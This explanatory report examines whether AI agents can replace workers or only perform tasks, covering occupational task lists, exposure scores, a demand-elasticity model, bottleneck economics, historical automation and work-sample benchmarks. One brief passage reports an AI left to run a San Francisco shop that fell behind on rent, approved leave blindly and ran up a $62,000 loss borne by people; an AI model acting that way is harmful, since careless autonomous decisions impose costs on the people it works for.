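# Can AI systems replace workers, or only perform tasks? The evidence and how to test it

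## What counts as replacing a worker rather than doing a task?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, using software tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or an email account, to reach a goal. Companies now sell agents for ordinary office work. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, described the September launch of a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a demonstration, the model formatted a legal contract while handling other errands, and OpenAI said it could also lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. Employers pay people to do these tasks, but whether an employer could manage without those people is a separate question, and people disagree about it partly because they use the word "replace" differently.

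Labour substitution means an employer gets the same output with fewer paid human hours because AI does the work. Augmentation means AI raises what a worker produces while the worker stays in charge. Both can happen in the same office. If agents take over two-fifths of the hours that five accounts clerks work, an employer who wants the same output needs only three clerks. Two people lose their jobs, although no agent does anyone's whole job, and each of the remaining three produces more than before. An employer with a backlog might keep all five to clear it.

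Counting agent hours does not show whether AI is replacing workers or only doing tasks. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, or about three-quarters of the combined total. Friar says people there still set the research priorities and judge the results, which makes this augmentation, but a research group that had dismissed half its staff could have the same ratio.

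### One clerk at four levels

For a clerk in the accounts department of a small building-supplies firm, matching one supplier's invoice to the order form and recording the amount is a task, meaning a single piece of work with a recognisable result. Paying suppliers is a job function, meaning a group of related tasks: receiving invoices, checking them, chasing a manager for approval, scheduling payments and talking to suppliers who ask about payment. The clerk's job is everything this person does and is responsible for at this employer, which at a small firm may also include payroll, bank deposits and stock records.

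An occupation is a category of similar jobs across employers. The US government's O\*NET OnLine page *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* counts 1,613,400 employees in this occupation in 2024 and lists job titles including Accounting Assistant and Accounts Payable Clerk. An older entry with the same title, from the US labour statistics bureau, describes some clerks who keep an entire company's books and others who handle only specific accounts. An agent that pays suppliers reliably might leave an accounts payable clerk at a large company with very little to do, but barely change the work of a bookkeeper who keeps all of a company's books. The claim "AI can replace accounts clerks" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies which jobs it covers.

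Jobs also change while their titles stay the same. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, some of which become a regular part of their work. A test based on an outdated job description can miss these added tasks.

### What a task list leaves out

Most attempts to count what AI could do in an economy start from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US database that breaks occupations into tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls it the standard tool and says it covers about 1,000 jobs. The information comes from people who hold the jobs and from occupational experts, and one release used these sources to update 100 occupations. Workers who answer the survey can propose missing tasks, which analysts review to identify what O\*NET calls "emerging tasks". Tasks have ratings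 for importance, relevance and frequency, so a researcher can give more weight to daily tasks than to yearly ones. Economists can then estimate an occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up.

The O\*NET database changes slowly. Its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records new task ratings for 78 occupations, fewer than one in ten, in release 30.0. In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) draw the same kind of information from job advertisements, partly because surveys are so infrequent.

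The list for the accounts clerk has 28 tasks, including matching order forms with invoices, preparing payroll, reconciling bank transactions and maintaining inventory records. It describes the clerk's output reasonably well, but it captures much less of why the firm trusts this person with its money.

The clerk's task list only partly covers noticing problems. It includes reporting discrepancies in the records, but not wondering why a familiar supplier has suddenly sent new bank details, because the figures on that invoice may all agree. O\*NET OnLine lists the capacity to notice problems as "problem sensitivity", but under abilities rather than tasks. It lists setting priorities under work activities, and 35% of the clerks surveyed said they had a lot of freedom to determine their tasks, priorities and goals. A study that scores AI only on the 28 tasks will not measure whether AI can notice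 such problems or set priorities.

Learning how the employer does things is even harder to find in the task list. One listed task is coding documents according to company procedures, but a clerk has to learn those procedures first, including the unwritten ones. The database groups clerks with occupations that usually need one or two years of training, some of it informal and from experienced colleagues.

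Workers also answer for mistakes. If the clerk pays an invoice twice, somebody has to ring the supplier, get the money back and explain what happened to the finance manager. The list doesn't include that, though 42% of clerks in the survey said their decisions had very important results for colleagues or the company. Relationships matter too. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, observed that people at OpenAI dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked. So an agent could send the same message as the clerk and get a slower answer.

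Task statements are also broad. Epoch AI complains that the nearest entry to an AI researcher starts with the task of analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers almost anything such a person does. Its alternative for AI research lists more than sixty narrower tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. At level 5, AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, but the distinction between levels 4 and 5 is useful because an employer whose agents all work at level 4 still needs people who understand the work well enough to approve it.

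### Three claims that people run together

"AI can do this work" may mean that AI can do the task, that it can do the job without human help, or that employers have stopped paying people for the work. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, business professor Ethan Mollick gives a clear example of AI doing a task without being able to do the whole job. Mollick gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model now more than a year old, an economics paper and its data archive, and asked it to replicate the findings. The model sorted the files, translated the statistical code into another programming language, worked through the results and reported that the findings had been reproduced. This would have taken many hours by hand. Mollick then spot-checked the output and had a second model repeat the exercise. Mollick's job also includes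 teaching, supporting students, administration and annual reports, and here it included choosing the paper and deciding whether to believe the answer.

Employers may also keep paying people to do a job that AI could do. Suppose an agent could run the building-supplies firm's payments for a year with nobody checking. The firm might still keep its clerk because suppliers want to talk to a person, its bank requires a named employee, or the owner can't tell that the agent is that good. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives similar reasons for expecting some occupations to outlast the automation of many of their tasks: customers want human contact, institutions require human accountability, and demand for work can rise when it becomes cheaper. Some of these reasons come from the job itself. If the role requires a human who can take responsibility, an agent that does everything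 else has not quite done the job. By contrast, the owner's ignorance delays adoption without limiting what the agent can do.

Employers can also give an AI a role before it is able to do the job. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese business outlet, recounts how an AI left to run a San Francisco shop fell behind on the rent, approved leave blindly and ran up a $62,000 loss in four months, which people bore.

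### Thresholds for "replaces workers"

Several definitions of advanced AI are based on labour. The best known is in OpenAI's Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the wording when it was new, in April of that year. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how "most" is measured. Counting tasks, hours or wages would give three different answers, and the Charter doesn't specify which to use. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that AGI has a smaller place in OpenAI's new statement of principles from April.

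Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* popularized a more concrete idea, the "drop-in remote worker". The employer gives an AI an account, access to a computer and some onboarding, then manages it like a new colleague who works from home. Miessler's *I Think AGI Just Happened* defines AGI similarly, as a product that anyone can install and then treat as a knowledge worker. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets a related threshold for a single profession. An "Automated Coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This choice is hypothetical, so a company that can have both could pass the threshold without dismissing anyone.

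Expert surveys use the strictest wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers when there would be "full automation of labor", meaning when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation counts once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to disregard roles where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Even this definition could therefore be met while most people still had their jobs.

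| Threshold | Quality | Supervision | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in the OpenAI Charter | Better than humans, but which humans is open | "Highly autonomous", with no limit on checking | No condition | No exclusion, though "most" may let a system pass without it |
| Drop-in remote worker | As good as a hire, whether average or excellent | As much as a new employee gets, an amount nobody has fixed | No condition | Outside the definition |
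| Full automation of labour | Better than human workers, with no percentile | None, since the machines work unaided | Cheaper than people, but whether setup and errors count is open | Inside the definition |

Asking about tasks rather than occupations moves forecasts by decades. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that beat human workers on quality and cost at every task. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2116 for the question about every occupation. This is odd, since occupations consist of tasks, and machines that win at all tasks should be able to do all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Respondents may have read "occupation" as including physical work, or assumed, despite the instructions, that full automation required adoption. Those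 asked about occupations had also just considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that alone may have pushed their answers later.

The dates the survey predicted now look unreliable. In autumn 2023, respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Friar reports that by September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. The 69-year gap between the answers to the two questions is still informative, because the same research community answered both at the same time.

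Other surveys have tried to define the threshold more precisely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition specifies the quality standard and the year of comparison, but not the cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, concerns AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, in 2047.

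### General substitutes, or tools inside jobs

Some people think agents are already close to being general substitutes for anyone who works at a computer. Fried reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though Brockman leaves users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies. In 2026, Miessler was 85% sure that a drop-in knowledge worker had arrived with Anthropic's product Claude Tag, and he stressed that agents had lacked integration with the workplace more than a better model. A serious argument for substitution is that a remote employee reads messages, uses software and sends back results, and an agent can do all of that. If the remaining gaps are in memory, access and knowledge of the firm, product engineers may be able to close them quickly, and for many jobs at once.

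Others think agents remain tools for doing tasks within jobs that people hold. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects AI to amplify human work and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of a job. Narayanan still expects very large effects, comparing AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution and predicting that future jobs will look radically different. The argument allows for an exception if something breaks the pattern in the future, such as AI that improves itself. On this view, better models keep changing which tasks people do, but people still choose the goals and take responsibility for the results.

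The two camps differ most over the parts of the clerk's job that the task list omits. If noticing, prioritising and learning the firm's habits are skills, better agents will acquire them. Answering for mistakes seems more like a role that other people grant, and it is less clear that an agent could gain it through capability alone. Under a labour-based definition, stronger demonstrations will not settle whether AI can replace workers. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that AGI had already arrived under competing definitions. The claim could be certified under a performance-based definition, but it could be neither confirmed nor rejected under the economic definitions because the evidence did not cover labour substitution.

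## If AI can do most of a job's tasks, does the job disappear?

A job can survive after AI automates most of its tasks, and the occupation may employ more people than before. The outcome depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, whether the remaining tasks still need a person, and whether AI eventually does those too. Exposure scores, which many headlines about AI and jobs are based on, contain almost no information about these factors.

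### What an exposure score measures

In a widely cited early estimate, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation, meaning in occupations with a probability of being automatable above 70%. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to read the O\*NET task lists of 70 occupations, and gave each occupation a 1 if they thought existing technology could do all of its tasks, or a 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability for 702 occupations, including 98% for bookkeeping and accounts clerks.

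The model reproduced the hand labels well, even for occupations left out of the fitting. That shows the labels were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. The researchers had labelled 37 occupations fully automatable, including accountants and auditors. Three years later, Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, pointed out that none of the 37 had been completely automated. The model's estimates also didn't always match the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes that the model gave restaurant servers a 94% probability of automation, although the researchers had labelled them not automatable.

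Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", so they are not refuted by the fact that the United States still has plenty of accounts clerks. They allowed perhaps a decade or two for the technology, and left out wages, equipment prices and regulation. They also ignored the possibility that a machine might give workers time for other tasks.

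Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do quite different tasks. For example, only 24% of accounts clerks worked without group work or face-to-face contact. Using a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, they estimated how those tasks related to the earlier scores and predicted a score for each worker. By this method, only 9% of US workers passed the 70% mark.

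The drop from 47% to 9% is less reassuring than it looks. The new method moved risk scores away from both extremes, so fewer people could score above a fixed threshold. It also still relied on the original expert judgements about what machines could do. And working with other people was a better sign that a job was safe from automation in 2016 than it is now, because AI agents can write to suppliers and answer their questions.

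The score most people cite today comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which covers large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 each judged whether AI could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering quality. A task is labeled E1 if the language model alone could do this, E2 if it would take extra software built on the model, and E0 otherwise. Each occupation then gets three scores. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, the middle one also counts each E2 task as half, and the highest counts E1 and E2 tasks equally.

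An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, has an exposure of 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the score. The national results also depend heavily on which score is used. On the middle score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Human ratings put the share of workers with over half their tasks exposed at 3% on the lowest score and up to 49% on the highest. Companies have since built much of the software that was hypothetical in 2023, so the higher figures are probably now the better guide to what AI can speed up. The raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they rated.

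A high exposure score does not predict job loss, even if every rating behind it is right. If AI halves the time needed for every task in a job, the job is 100% exposed, but half the work remains. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly avoid distinguishing tools that help workers from tools that displace them, and they do not predict adoption. Readers tend to miss such caveats. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas recounts how an exposure ranking by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, went viral as a guide to which jobs would vanish. The ranking was a weekend project in which a language model had rated how digital each job was.

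### From hours saved to people employed

How saved hours affect jobs depends on what happens to sales. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the labour in making a product, at negligible cost. Each unit then needs 1 − s times as much human labour as before. If labour was the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 1 − s times its old level.

How much more people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, sales change by the factor (1 − s)^(−e). Labour demand is labour per unit times units sold, so it changes by the factor

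(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

If AI does half the work, s = 0.5 and the price halves. With an elasticity of e = 0.5, sales rise by 41% and firms need about 71% as many hours as before. With e = 1, sales double and labour demand stays the same. With e = 2, sales quadruple and labour demand doubles. The accounts department that went from five clerks to three in the earlier example had an elasticity of zero, because a company does not receive more supplier invoices when processing them becomes cheaper. A bookkeeping firm that sells the same service to small businesses might find many new customers at a lower price.

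| Share of labour AI does | Labour demand if e = 0.5 | If e = 1 | If e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 times | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 90% | 0.32 times | Unchanged | 10 times |
| 98% | 0.14 times | Unchanged | 50 times |
| 100% | None | None | None |

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that there might instead be less work and fewer people doing it. For everyone to stay fully employed on the remaining 10%, customers would have to buy ten times as much, which seems unlikely for most products.

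The derivation also assumes that wages and quality stay the same and that workers can switch to whatever tasks are left. The assumption that labour is the only cost inflates the predicted labour demand more. If wages make up half the price, halving the labour needed per unit cuts the price by only a quarter. With e = 2, sales then rise by 78% and labour demand falls by 11%, whereas under the simple formula it would double. If a firm with little competition keeps the saving as profit, the price stays the same and labour demand halves.

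The formula breaks down at s = 1, when AI does all the work. With elastic demand, the formula gives labour demand that goes to infinity as s approaches 1, because the price approaches zero and sales grow without limit. But at s = 1 each unit needs no labour, so labour demand is zero however many units are sold. In practice the decline starts earlier, because AI costs something to run, which keeps the price above zero. If that cost is 5% of the old price per unit and e = 2, labour demand peaks at five times its original level when AI does 95% of the work, then drops to 2.8 times at 99% and 0.4 times at 99.9%. These multiples aren't literal predictions, because people eventually have enough of most things. But an occupation can grow for a long time under automation and then shrink quickly, even if AI keeps making the same kind of progress.

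### Bottlenecks and the value of what is left

The formula gives every hour of work the same weight, but in most jobs some tasks are essential to the rest. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot yet do and without which the rest of the job has little value. For example, the accounts clerk's payment run is worthless or even harmful if nobody notices that a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details.

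The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities. With ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 each, the product is 0.90. If the quality of one task falls to 0.5, the product falls to 0.46. Better work on any task therefore makes good work on the others more valuable.

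*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for each of the others and does them better. Imas gives a simple version in which quality is proportional to time. Start with ten tasks, each at a quality of 1, so output is also 1. If AI takes over five at the same quality, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the remaining five, and output becomes 2^5, or 32. Even if the AI were only half as good at its five tasks as the worker had been, output would still be 1.

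The figure of 32 assumes that doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality. That might be partly true for a lawyer thinking about strategy, but a clerk who has already checked a bank account number gains little by checking it for another hour. Even under this assumption, the gain eventually disappears. If AI keeps taking over tasks at a quality of 1, output peaks at about 39 when the worker has four tasks left, falls to 10 when one is left, and returns to 1 when none are. The last task is therefore hard to automate profitably, because AI has to compete with someone who now spends all day on it instead of a tenth of the day.

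Gans and Goldfarb argue that ordinary exposure indices, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. They also find that firms may automate in jumps even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the payoff from automating the next.

Tasks can also depend on each other in quantity. Economists speak of "weak links" when tasks are poor substitutes, so that doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. Suppose ten clerks each handle one of ten equally long steps in paying suppliers, and AI takes over nine steps. If the other nine clerks cannot learn the last step, the firm pays no more invoices than before, because the tenth clerk was already working at full capacity. That clerk is now in a strong bargaining position. If all ten can do the last step, the firm could pay ten times as many invoices, but if it has no more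 invoices than before, ten clerks are competing for one job. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bottlenecks are tighter when tasks are poor substitutes and when workers are slow to move between tasks. By default, the model lets workers move freely.

Partial automation raises the value of the remaining human work when that work is essential, AI does it badly, and people can put the freed time to good use. But higher value doesn't always mean more jobs. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how pay and employment depend on which part of a job the technology removes. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the unusual cases and client conversations remain. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most expert part instead, more people qualify, and the occupation may grow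 while its pay falls.

The gain can end before AI is better than people at the bottleneck. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several consecutive steps as a chain. A firm may then leave a step inside the chain to AI even when a person has the advantage at that step. They also find that, in practice, AI is more likely to perform a step when it performs the neighbouring ones. By this logic, an approval is less likely to stay with a person if it falls in the middle of an automated process than if it comes at the end.

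Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than any other. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the employer spends the money and still pays the salary. If it is the only task left, the employer no longer has to pay the salary. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores. A reader's comment under the article concludes that office workers' value may keep rising until employers can automate their last task, and then collapse. Gans says the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may be more productive than ever while the employer has a better alternative.

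### What earlier automation did to occupations

Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operators, that disappeared largely because of automation. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32, such as boarding-house keepers, disappeared because demand for the service fell, and five, such as telegraph operators, because the technology they used became obsolete. Elevator operators fit the theory well, since almost the whole job consisted of one task. Even so, Americans took about half a century after the invention of the automatic elevator to become comfortable riding in one.

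Over the same 60 years, machines took over a huge number of tasks, but they nearly always automated only part of an occupation. Bessen's most extreme example is from the 19th century, when machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of weavers still grew, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. In the simple formula, this growth requires an elasticity above 1.

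The census count can hide large job losses, because an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers still counts as a survivor. Workers also lose their jobs when another occupation absorbs their tasks. Desktop publishing let graphic designers compose pages themselves, so there were more designers and fewer typesetters. In US data from 1980 to 2013, Bessen found that occupations with average computer use grew about 1.7% a year faster than those with none. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers, which offset most of the gain and left about 0.45% a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing.

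Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) is also the source of a popular example in debates about automation, that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) repeats the figures. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Cash machines let banks run each branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more. MX's *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers But Today's Tech Will*, a blog post from a company that sells banking technology, says that the average urban branch went from 21 tellers to 13. With that reduction, banks needed about 1.6 times as many branches to employ the same number of tellers.

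Then bank branches started to close. *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024) puts the peak at 90,783 branches in 2009 and describes the closures of the following decade as unprecedented. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) reports rapid shrinkage after nearly half a century of expansion. The surviving branches are also quieter. Using data from the consultancy Curinos, *Too Many Tellers Or Too Few Transactions?* (Hovet, 2024) found 37% fewer transactions per branch in 2023 than in 2019, a period that includes the pandemic. In the least busy branches, a full-time teller handled about 40 transactions a day. These figures count branches and transactions, not tellers, but cheaper branches could support teller jobs only while banks wanted more branches.

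Cash machines took over one of the bank teller's tasks and left the others in the branch. Online banking lets customers skip the branch, including the tasks that no machine there had automated. If tellers eventually disappear, a census count like Bessen's might well classify the cause as falling demand or obsolescence, as with telegraph operators, rather than automation. The statement that "automation has eliminated one occupation" therefore understates technology's effect on occupations, even if the count is correct.

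### Spread across the job, or concentrated in a few tasks

A study of AI itself supports the idea that the pattern of exposure matters as well as the average. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used US CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who develop AI applications at each firm and extracted descriptions of those applications from their CVs. They then measured how similar each description was to the O\*NET tasks of the firm's other occupations. Their score reflects AI that a particular firm was building, whereas the scores of Frey and Osborne and of Eloundou and colleagues rate what technology could do anywhere.

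Hampole and colleagues summarise each occupation's exposure at a firm by its average across tasks and by how concentrated it is in a few of them. Two occupations can have the same average exposure but differ in how concentrated it is. A customer service chatbot affects most of a service agent's tasks, so even a mediocre one reduces the need for agents. Software that files expense reports takes over one task completely, and the employee can spend the time on something else.

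Firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't, so simply comparing them could mislead. Hampole and colleagues therefore relied on firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. If a university starts producing more AI graduates, the firms that already hire there can adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons that have little to do with their own prospects. The study found that an increase of one standard deviation in average exposure, roughly a typical difference between occupations, reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration raised the share by about 7.5%. An earlier version of the study used firms' links with the employers they hire from instead of universities, and found a similar reduction of 14% and increase of 8%.

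The net effect was small. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. But firms that adopted AI also grew faster, and they employed many people in exposed occupations, so those occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. Food preparation workers' share also fell, even though AI did hardly any of their tasks, because their employers were less likely to adopt AI and grew more slowly.

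This is good evidence that AI can replace labour in tasks without a large fall in employment. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the data end in 2023 and mostly concern earlier machine learning, such as prediction software that a firm's own staff built for a particular purpose. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI. They may be right, but the strength of those forces could be very different. Having exposure concentrated in a few tasks helps workers only if they have other work to move to. An agent that can use email, spreadsheets and the payment system is more like the chatbot than the expense software, because it raises average exposure across the whole job.

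### If agents reach the last tasks

The most serious objection to taking reassurance from past automation is that earlier machines were specialised. A power loom did not get better at a weaver's other tasks, and cash machines did not become able to discuss mortgages. Workers could move to the remaining tasks, which machines could not do for decades. General agents improve at many tasks at the same time, including the ones people have just moved to. If they become able to do every task in a computer-based job, the right comparison is the elevator operator, whose occupation was eliminated by automation, and the hundreds of occupations that survived partial automation are little guide to what will happen. Bessen himself distinguishes complete automation, which implies a net loss of jobs, from partial automation, which does not, and he allowed in 2016 that future AI might automate whole jobs.

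New tasks could still keep people employed. Gans points to work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which technology displaces labour from some tasks but creates others where people have the advantage. In the past, a new task almost automatically went to a person, because no existing machine could do it. But with general agents, a firm that invents a new kind of office task may give it to an agent from the first day.

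How quickly AI will automate the last tasks is also uncertain, and progress on the first 90% is a poor guide to it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation that depends on accumulated data. In one case of the model, labour's share of tasks shrinks as a power law, so it falls slowly in the long run. For example, if the share halves each time the elapsed time doubles, and people still do 10% of tasks after ten years, they do 5% after twenty and 1% only after a hundred. If demand is elastic, that 1% might employ a lot of people.

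This is one model, though, and it assumes that tasks can't be automated until data is available. That may not be true of agents that can learn a firm's procedures from a manual and a few corrections. History is strong evidence that a job can survive the automation of most of its tasks, but it includes very few cases of a technology that could go on to learn the remaining ones.

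## How well do AI agents do on samples of professional work?

A work-sample benchmark is a fixed set of professional tasks on which people or software grade AI output against human work or a marking scheme. Exposure scores estimate how AI could affect a task, whereas a benchmark requires the agent to produce the work itself, such as a spreadsheet or video. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of tasks in GDPval but on at most 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Newer models do far better on the Remote Labor Index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. These scores depend heavily on which work each benchmark's makers picked, what they gave the agent and how they judged the result, so none of them is the share of computer work that AI can do.

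### GDPval: office tasks compared blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

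*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, summarises one of the tasks. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to quote a price to a prospective client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet, and returns an Excel file.

OpenAI has made 220 of the tasks public, and experts from the relevant occupation grade the results on these. They read the request and rank the deliverables without labels showing who made them, which takes over an hour per comparison. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included its name. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its deliverable beats or ties the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest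 score at launch, 47.6%. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

A win in GDPval means that an expert preferred the AI's file to the professional's, but two human experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. The score also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A report that loses because the professional's charts look nicer counts the same as one that loses because its total is wrong, although the wrong total could cost an employer a lot more.

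In the launch results, Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini lost most often because they had not followed the instructions fully, and Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files. GPT-5 followed instructions better but lost mainly on formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work, including by viewing its files as images. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Benchmark results therefore depend partly on how well someone has set up the model.

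Many recent GDPval figures come from a different test, GDPval-AA, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models. It runs every model on the public GDPval tasks in the same agent software, and an AI judge compares the models' outputs with each other. The result is an Elo rating, as in chess. The comparison includes no human work, so the rating doesn't directly measure parity with professionals. Ratings also can't be compared between versions of the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 1932 on the earlier version in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Claude Opus 5 leads on GDPval-AA v2 with 1861 (DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*), but the lower score doesn't mean Opus 5 is worse.

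### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients paid for

To build the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI bought finished work from freelancers (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 per sample of past work. They then selected 240 projects from a pool of 550 such samples and a few dozen projects found elsewhere. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and had cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects are very large.

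Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The work includes 3D modelling, architecture, video, graphic design, audio, games and data analysis. The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's result at least as good as the freelancer's.

One project starts with an engagement ring that has a rectangular, emerald-cut stone. The client wants the same design with a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The brief asks for a new 3D model and photorealistic images in rose gold and yellow gold. The agent receives the brief, a photo of the original ring and a table of its specifications. It gets one attempt and cannot ask the client questions.

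The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, shows how three newer models handled this project. Each had up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D modelling. Once the agent had a draft, a second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, took screenshots and sent back criticism. The first agent revised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out.

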